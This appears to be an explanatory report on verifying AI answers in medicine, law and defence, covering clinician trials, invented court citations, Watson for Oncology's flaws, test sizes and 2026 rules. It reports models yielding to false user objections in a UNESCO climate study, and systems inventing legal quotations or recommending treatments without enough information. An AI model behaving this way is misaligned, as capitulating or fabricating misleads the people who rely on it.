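Two other trials compared doctors with and without a language model, but their results differ on how much it helped. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results of the first, a 2024 trial of GPT-4 with 50 doctors. In the second, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan completed the study after training in AI. The last column of the table shows the model's score when used alone, calculated by adding the difference each trial reported to the score of the group the model was compared with.

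| | Doctors without a model | Doctors with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Pakistan trial | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |

The gain in Pakistan was 27.5 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the doctors took about as long per case with the model as without it. The two-point gain in the 2024 trial could easily be due to chance.

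Training may explain part of the difference, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests in its summary of earlier work. The starting scores also matter, because doctors who scored 42.6% without a model had much more room to improve than doctors who scored 74%.

In both trials the model alone did better than the doctors who could use it. Some doctors must have ignored good advice, asked for it in a way that produced worse answers, or not asked at all. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it complicates the usual remedy of more scepticism. A doctor who rejects more of the model's advice will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers, which were far more common in these cases.

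A comparison of the two Pakistani trials is only suggestive, because they recruited different doctors and may have used different cases. Doctors given faulty advice on half of their cases scored 73.3%, compared with 42.6% for doctors with no model in the other trial. That might mean that even quite unreliable advice is better than none.

### Does a confident tone make errors harder to catch?

Fluent, assured wording could make automation bias worse by making an answer seem more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly. The participant who trusted a chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident" is only one example, and might not have made a better decision if the same advice had been worded more cautiously.

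There is better evidence that an added warning helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted serious errors in three. One group saw only the advice, while the second also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

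The doctors who saw a warning evidently made good use of it. Because they saw the light and the general accuracy figure together, the trial can't separate the effects of the two. The trial also probably overstates how well the lights work. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families, and other models can probably spot errors that researchers insert by hand, but an error that all the models share might get a green light.

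Someone who suspects an error may tell the chatbot that it is wrong, but if it then apologises and changes its answer, the user has learned very little about whether the first answer was wrong. In the climate study for UNESCO, researchers repeatedly disputed correct answers from 15 models, and every model eventually agreed with a false claim. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Eight out of ten changes to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection.

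### Invented citations in court

Court filings are an unusually good place to see whether professionals catch such errors, because a judge or an opponent can look up every case a lawyer cites. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with false AI-generated material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

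The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them $5,000, mainly for failing to correct the record after others raised the problem.

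The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a similar mistake that year by a lawyer in Louisiana, who wrote a brief with Claude. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft, so the lawyer asked Claude to correct them. He believed the new version was accurate and filed it without reading it through. The judge found seven more quotations that were either missing from the decisions the lawyer had cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

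The clerk's check worked, and the lawyer had clear evidence that the system was inventing quotations in that document. He could have looked up each quotation in the original decision. Instead, he asked the same model to fix the document, which took less effort and gave him another one that looked correct.

Other lawyers give simpler reasons for skipping the check. One told a court he hadn't known that AI often invents legal sources, so he hadn't checked the quotations against a more reliable source, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. Charlotin's data also suggest that time pressure is a reason. He adds that no lawyer knows every past case, so a citation in the right format looks real until someone searches for it.

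Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in the database involve people who represented themselves. They often can't get a lawyer, and they are less likely than lawyers to know how to look up a decision. The total is therefore not a count of careless lawyers.

The number of cases seems to be falling after a steep rise. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter, though some decisions may reach him late. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. More careful checking by lawyers could produce the same trend, and we can't separate the two effects from the counts alone.

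Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, "all things considered", and that invented material is not a major problem. He is probably right that it affects a small share of all filings. But his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show how often such errors go unnoticed, because it includes mainly cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. A false citation that nobody looked up isn't counted. Errors in describing real decisions are even more likely to go unnoticed, since looking up the case name doesn't expose them.

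Courts have a safeguard that a patient at home lacks, because the other side has the skill and motive to find errors. But this safeguard can fail, as in a 2026 civil case in Mississippi where lawyers on both sides filed AI-assisted briefs that cited cases that didn't exist. The judge fined four of them a total of $8,000 and barred two from her district's court for two years. She also criticised the practice of local lawyers acting as a "rubberstamp" for briefs.

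## What should be checked before an answer is relied on in medicine, law or defence?

Before relying on an answer where a mistake could cause serious harm, people should check that the system interpreted the question as they meant it and that an independent source supports the answer. They should also check that someone has tested the system on cases like theirs, that it can decline to answer, and that someone will track the results. Hospitals around the world bought Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer adviser, when most of these checks were weak or missing.

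### What Watson for Oncology learned from

Watson for Oncology took a cancer patient's details and listed treatments, marked green for recommended, orange for worth considering and red for not recommended. IBM began training it in 2012 with Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a leading cancer hospital in New York. By 2018, 230 hospitals were using it, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

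IBM's executives said that the software had learned from MSK's patient records, but internal slides that STAT obtained describe patients made up by MSK's doctors and IBM's engineers. One or two doctors per type of cancer decided which treatments the software should recommend for them. There were 635 such cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. MSK replied that invented cases can follow current treatment standards, while real records reflect older ones.

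That is a reasonable defence of using invented patients, but it doesn't address the larger problem. The software learned what MSK's doctors preferred without being taught which treatments had worked. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of STAT's investigation, explains that the training took no account of whether patients lived or died.

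The software showed journal articles and other background with each recommendation, but it searched for these separately and did not use them to choose the treatment. Users could easily get the wrong impression of how it chose. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of the two American hospitals using the product, a senior doctor said staff described it to patients as "a worldwide consultation".

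In one plainly dangerous recommendation in the slides, the software proposed chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label warns of severe or fatal haemorrhage. MSK said it believed the recommendation came from a system test, not from a real patient's care. The slides don't mention harm to anyone, and Casey Ross, one of STAT's reporters, says in Aventine's *How IBM's Big Bet Failed* that he never got an example of it. There is good evidence that the software gave unsafe advice but none that it hurt a patient, though there was no study that would have detected such harm.

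### What agreement with doctors can prove

Most studies of the product measured concordance, which is how often its advice matched what doctors had chosen. An unpublished Danish study found concordance of about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the product. Elsewhere, concordance reached 96% for some cancers.

Part of the variation comes from how researchers count agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies, seven of which gave full figures for a total of 1,738 patients. Doctors chose one of Watson's green treatments for 55% of these patients and an orange one for another 29%, so the agreement rate is 55% if only green treatments count and 84% if orange ones count too. Doctors chose a treatment Watson had marked as not recommended for about 10% of the patients, and one it didn't offer for the remaining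 6%.

None of these figures shows who was right. Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients, and a system agrees with them on 80. If the doctors were wrong and the system was right in all 20 disagreements, the system is right about all 100 patients. If the doctors were right in all 20, the system is right about only 60. A system that always agreed with the doctors would be right as often as they were and of little use to them. A manager at a Dutch company that was working with IBM told STAT that he cared less about agreement than about whether the system would "challenge us in our thinking".

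In a better design, other doctors judge both treatments without knowing which is which. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) used this design at a hospital in Bangkok for *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. The clinicians had treated their patients without seeing Watson's advice. Where their treatment differed from Watson's recommendation, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists compared the two.

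| Result | Pairs of treatments |
|---|---|
| Same treatment, so the panel didn't review it | 166 |
| Different, both acceptable | 53 |
| Only Watson's treatment unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the clinicians' treatment unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |
| Total | 313 |

Adding the rows gives 75 unacceptable treatments from Watson (24%) and 47 from the clinicians (15%). Chance would produce a split as uneven as 47 to 19 only about once in a thousand times. The study's abstract correctly emphasises that 70% of Watson's options were identical to the clinicians' treatment or acceptable alternatives to it, but it omits this comparison.

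The study's design favoured the clinicians in some ways and Watson in others. "Acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's own practice, which gave its clinicians an advantage. But the study left out cases where Watson's treatment wasn't available in Thailand, and it counted a match with any of Watson's green options as agreement. Several of the researchers worked for IBM. The panel did not review the 166 identical pairs, so it could not have found an error that Watson and the clinicians shared.

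Even this study measured opinions about treatments, not what happened to patients. To find that out, researchers would have to assign patients or hospitals at random to care with or without the software, then compare survival and side effects. In 2017 IBM said it was pursuing studies of the software's effect on doctors and patients but had completed none. Its deputy health chief, Andrew Norden, warned in one of the leaked presentations that a rigorous study at that stage could be "embarrassing at best".

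### How much confidence a decision needs

By the earlier break-even rule, if a right answer gains 1 unit, a wrong one costs 99 and abstaining does neither, acting is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. If the chance of being right is p, the expected result of acting is

p − 99(1 − p) = 100p − 99

At 98%, a hundred decisions would bring 98 right answers worth 98 units and two wrong ones costing 198.

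The 99% has to cover both reading the question correctly and answering it correctly. If the chance of a correct reading is only 98%, better answers cannot raise the total to 99% unless some misreadings lead to the right answer by luck.

The weakest assumption is that abstaining does no harm. A cancer patient still needs treatment when the system abstains, so somebody else has to decide. Suppose a doctor who is right 95% of the time makes the decision. Under the formula, the doctor's decisions are worth −4 on average, while those of a system that is right 97% of the time are worth −2. The system is therefore better than the doctor, even though it misses the 99% threshold. A specialist who is right 99.5% of the time would be better than both, with decisions worth 0.5 on average, or −0.5 if waiting for an appointment subtracts 1 unit.

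The people setting the threshold for when a system answers need to know what will happen when it doesn't. They also have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. This varies from one treatment or legal filing to the next, so a software company can't set one threshold for all its customers.

### How many cases a test needs

A threshold of 99% or more is only useful if someone can show that the system meets it. If a system's true error rate is e and the test cases are independent, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − e)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, the test has to be long enough that a system with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

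0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2,995

The system must answer about 3,000 test cases without an error. It can pass with an error only if the test is longer and the testers fixed its length in advance.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

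By this standard, the Bangkok study was small. Even if the panel had found nothing wrong with any of Watson's 313 treatments, the study would have shown only that the error rate was below about 1%.

Strict tests also reject good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. Testers can allow a few errors in a longer test, but that takes more time and money.

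The test cases have to be independent, so 100 questions reworded 30 times each don't count as 3,000. They also have to resemble the cases the system will be used on. Watson for Oncology covered 13 cancers by 2018, and guaranteeing an error rate below 0.1% for each one separately would take about 39,000 cases. The answer key has to be reliable too. If it is wrong once in 200 cases, a perfect system will appear to make about 15 errors in 3,000, and the faulty keys in the medical tests described earlier suggest that one in 200 is optimistic.

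For some military questions, 3,000 real cases don't exist. An army can simulate thousands of missile launches to test a warning system, but this only measures the system's error rate on simulated launches. If a developer replaces the underlying model, the old test is weaker evidence about the new system.

### The evidence for each check

The first check is whether the system read its input correctly, because most other checks miss an error there. The MD Anderson cancer center in Texas spent more than three years and $60 million on its own Watson project before giving up. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their acronyms, shorthand and errors, was much harder than anyone had thought.

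In the Bangkok study, trained nurses entered each patient's details into Watson and a cancer specialist checked them, so a hospital that lets software read the notes unaided shouldn't expect results as good. Someone using a language model can do something similar by writing down the conditions before seeing an answer. A lawyer might list the court, the date and the stage of the case, and an intelligence analyst might list the area, the period and what counts as a military vehicle.

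The bevacizumab case shows the value of an independent source. The warning is on the drug's label, which neither IBM nor MSK wrote, and comparing the label with the patient's record would have caught the mistake. The articles Watson displayed were less independent, since MSK had selected some of them. Watson's advice also differed in places from the national treatment guidelines that American cancer doctors use. Specialists can have good reasons to depart from a guideline, but someone should have to give the reason before a patient gets the treatment.

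Results from one place may not hold in another. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects agreement rates for breast cancer of 93% in India, 79% in China and 76% in Thailand. Regional guidelines often explained the differences in Thailand, and cost was the main reason in China. The studies had different patients, so local practice doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, testing in New York would not have shown what patients in China could afford. The problem is greater in law, because the correct answer can change at a border. Some chatbots, for example, described one part of the UK's rules as if they applied everywhere.

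Ari Caroline, who worked on Watson for Oncology at MSK until 2014, told Aventine that it made recommendations even when it didn't have enough information. Its training may have encouraged this. STAT watched three MSK doctors decide what the software should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One objected that there was too little evidence to mark any treatment green, for recommended, but they had to continue, and none of the three colours they could choose from meant "nobody knows". A hospital can test a system for this fairly cheaply by taking cases it handles well, deleting an essential fact such as the stage of the cancer, and counting how often the system asks for it.

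A system that did well in tests before adoption can also go out of date. Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer, said that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week after one conference presentation, and that Watson couldn't change that fast. A regular audit would help. If a new guideline makes 5% of a system's answers wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 random answers has a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The reviewer has to know the new guideline, though. In one of the Bangkok cases, the panel found that both Watson's treatment and the clinicians' were out of date.

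Audits of this kind can reveal problems within weeks, while survival takes years to measure. A hospital needs both audits and survival data, because an answer can follow every current guideline and still be worse for patients than the alternative.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union has the most detailed rules, but they don't yet apply to the systems that matter most here. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "high-risk" systems under the AI Act to have an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in their instructions, but it gives no number. *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system and disregard or override its output. Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias.

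Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the earlier trial from Pakistan, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did much worse when they got faulty advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide the systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This is a strong criticism, because hospitals mostly control time pressure and the order in which doctors see information.

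An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to areas including the administration of justice and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision as reasons for the postponement. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The justice category covers tools that help courts and other bodies that settle disputes, so a law firm's research tool generally falls outside it. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

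In the United States, much software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The most relevant one, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes it, is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software for patients can still be a device, because the exemption only covers tools used by professionals.

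The new guidance is looser than the 2022 version. Software that gives only one recommendation used to fail the criteria, but the FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That makes sense when the software has assessed the case correctly. But if it has missed a condition such as severe bleeding, a single recommendation gives the doctor less reason to consider other options.

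Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) notes that the FDA also removed a discussion of automation bias from one criterion and withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. But according to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), a decision's urgency still counts against an exemption under another criterion, because doctors in a hurry have less time to consider other information.

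Stricter rules for language models may follow. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the proposed "competency assessment", which is loosely modelled on the training of doctors and consists of benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Companies might then have to monitor both their own product and the general-purpose model underneath it. These resemble the checks that Watson for Oncology lacked, but the FDA paper is not even draft guidance. It drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

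American courts have relied mostly on an old rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes lawyers responsible for what they sign and requires a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* used it to punish the invented citations. Some judges have also ordered lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. Such a certificate reminds lawyers of a duty to check that they already have under Rule 11. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring one in 2023 but dropped the idea in 2024.

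In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers AI output offered as evidence, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed from video. If a party offered such output without an expert witness, the judge would apply the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data, reliable methods, and reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. The last requirement is close to a check that the system answered the right question. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

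In defence, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers both weapons and software that advises commanders. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. It calls for well-defined uses, rigorous testing throughout a system's life, and training that helps personnel understand the system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding and does not set an acceptable error rate.

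### Guarantees first, or a comparison with people?

Some experts want proof that a system works before anyone uses it where failure causes harm. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) argues that such a system must be accurate for its purpose and give the same output for the same input every time, and that language models don't meet either requirement reliably enough. He wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules. He also cites Mary Cummings, who contrasts military drones, which had 30 years of sustained research and development by the armed forces, with generative AI, which had none before companies sold it widely. She would keep generative AI out of any role in controlling weapons.

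Others reply that medicine has never worked this way. Norden told STAT that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, because their value is obvious, and that the value of bringing the best information to medical decisions is just as obvious. Andrew Seidman, one of MSK's trainers, wanted to share its experience with doctors who rarely see a given cancer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the aim of safe and effective devices but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

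The parachute argument works when a benefit is so large that anyone can see it, so it fails for Watson for Oncology. The Danish hospital saw too little benefit to buy the product, and the Bangkok panel rejected Watson's treatments more often than the clinicians'. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, made a better argument when she told STAT that IBM should have had to prove safety and efficacy first.

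But the Bangkok figures are also evidence against requiring an absolute guarantee. The hospital's specialists judged 15% of its clinicians' treatments unacceptable, so a limit of 0.1% would have ruled out the clinicians too. In the Pakistan trial without planted errors, doctors did much better with a language model than without one. If those gains carried over to real patients, a hospital that waited for a guarantee would give worse care than it could have in the meantime.

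Carchidi's demand for consistency is also weaker protection than it seems, because a system that misreads a question the same way every time still meets it. Systems with explicit rules can offer guarantees, but, as with Lean proofs, these cover only the formal version of the question.

A hospital may be able to estimate how much delaying a system would change its number of errors without knowing whether the number would rise or fall. Suppose a hospital group makes 10,000 treatment decisions a month and its doctors make serious errors in 5% of them. If a system would reduce that rate to 3%, each month of waiting means 200 avoidable errors, but if it would raise the rate to 7%, each month of early use adds 200. A hospital that can't tell which is true has no reason to assume that adopting the system sooner would prevent errors.

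A hospital can test the system without waiting for a guarantee. It can first run the system silently, as the Bangkok study in effect did, and have specialists judge its advice against the doctors' decisions. This takes far fewer cases than proving an error rate of 0.1%, because the system and the doctors both make errors often enough to compare. If the system does well, the hospital can let randomly chosen doctors use it and follow their patients. This second step is needed because the silent test compares doctors with the tool alone, and a tool meant to support doctors should be judged by comparing doctors who use it with doctors who don't.

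This approach suits medicine better than defence, because in defence an enemy may study the system to find out what it misses. An error rate measured in last year's exercises could be much too low once opponents have learned which disguises work, even if the system beat human analysts in every exercise. The argument for strict limits is therefore strongest in defence, especially when a commander has only minutes to act and no independent source to consult.
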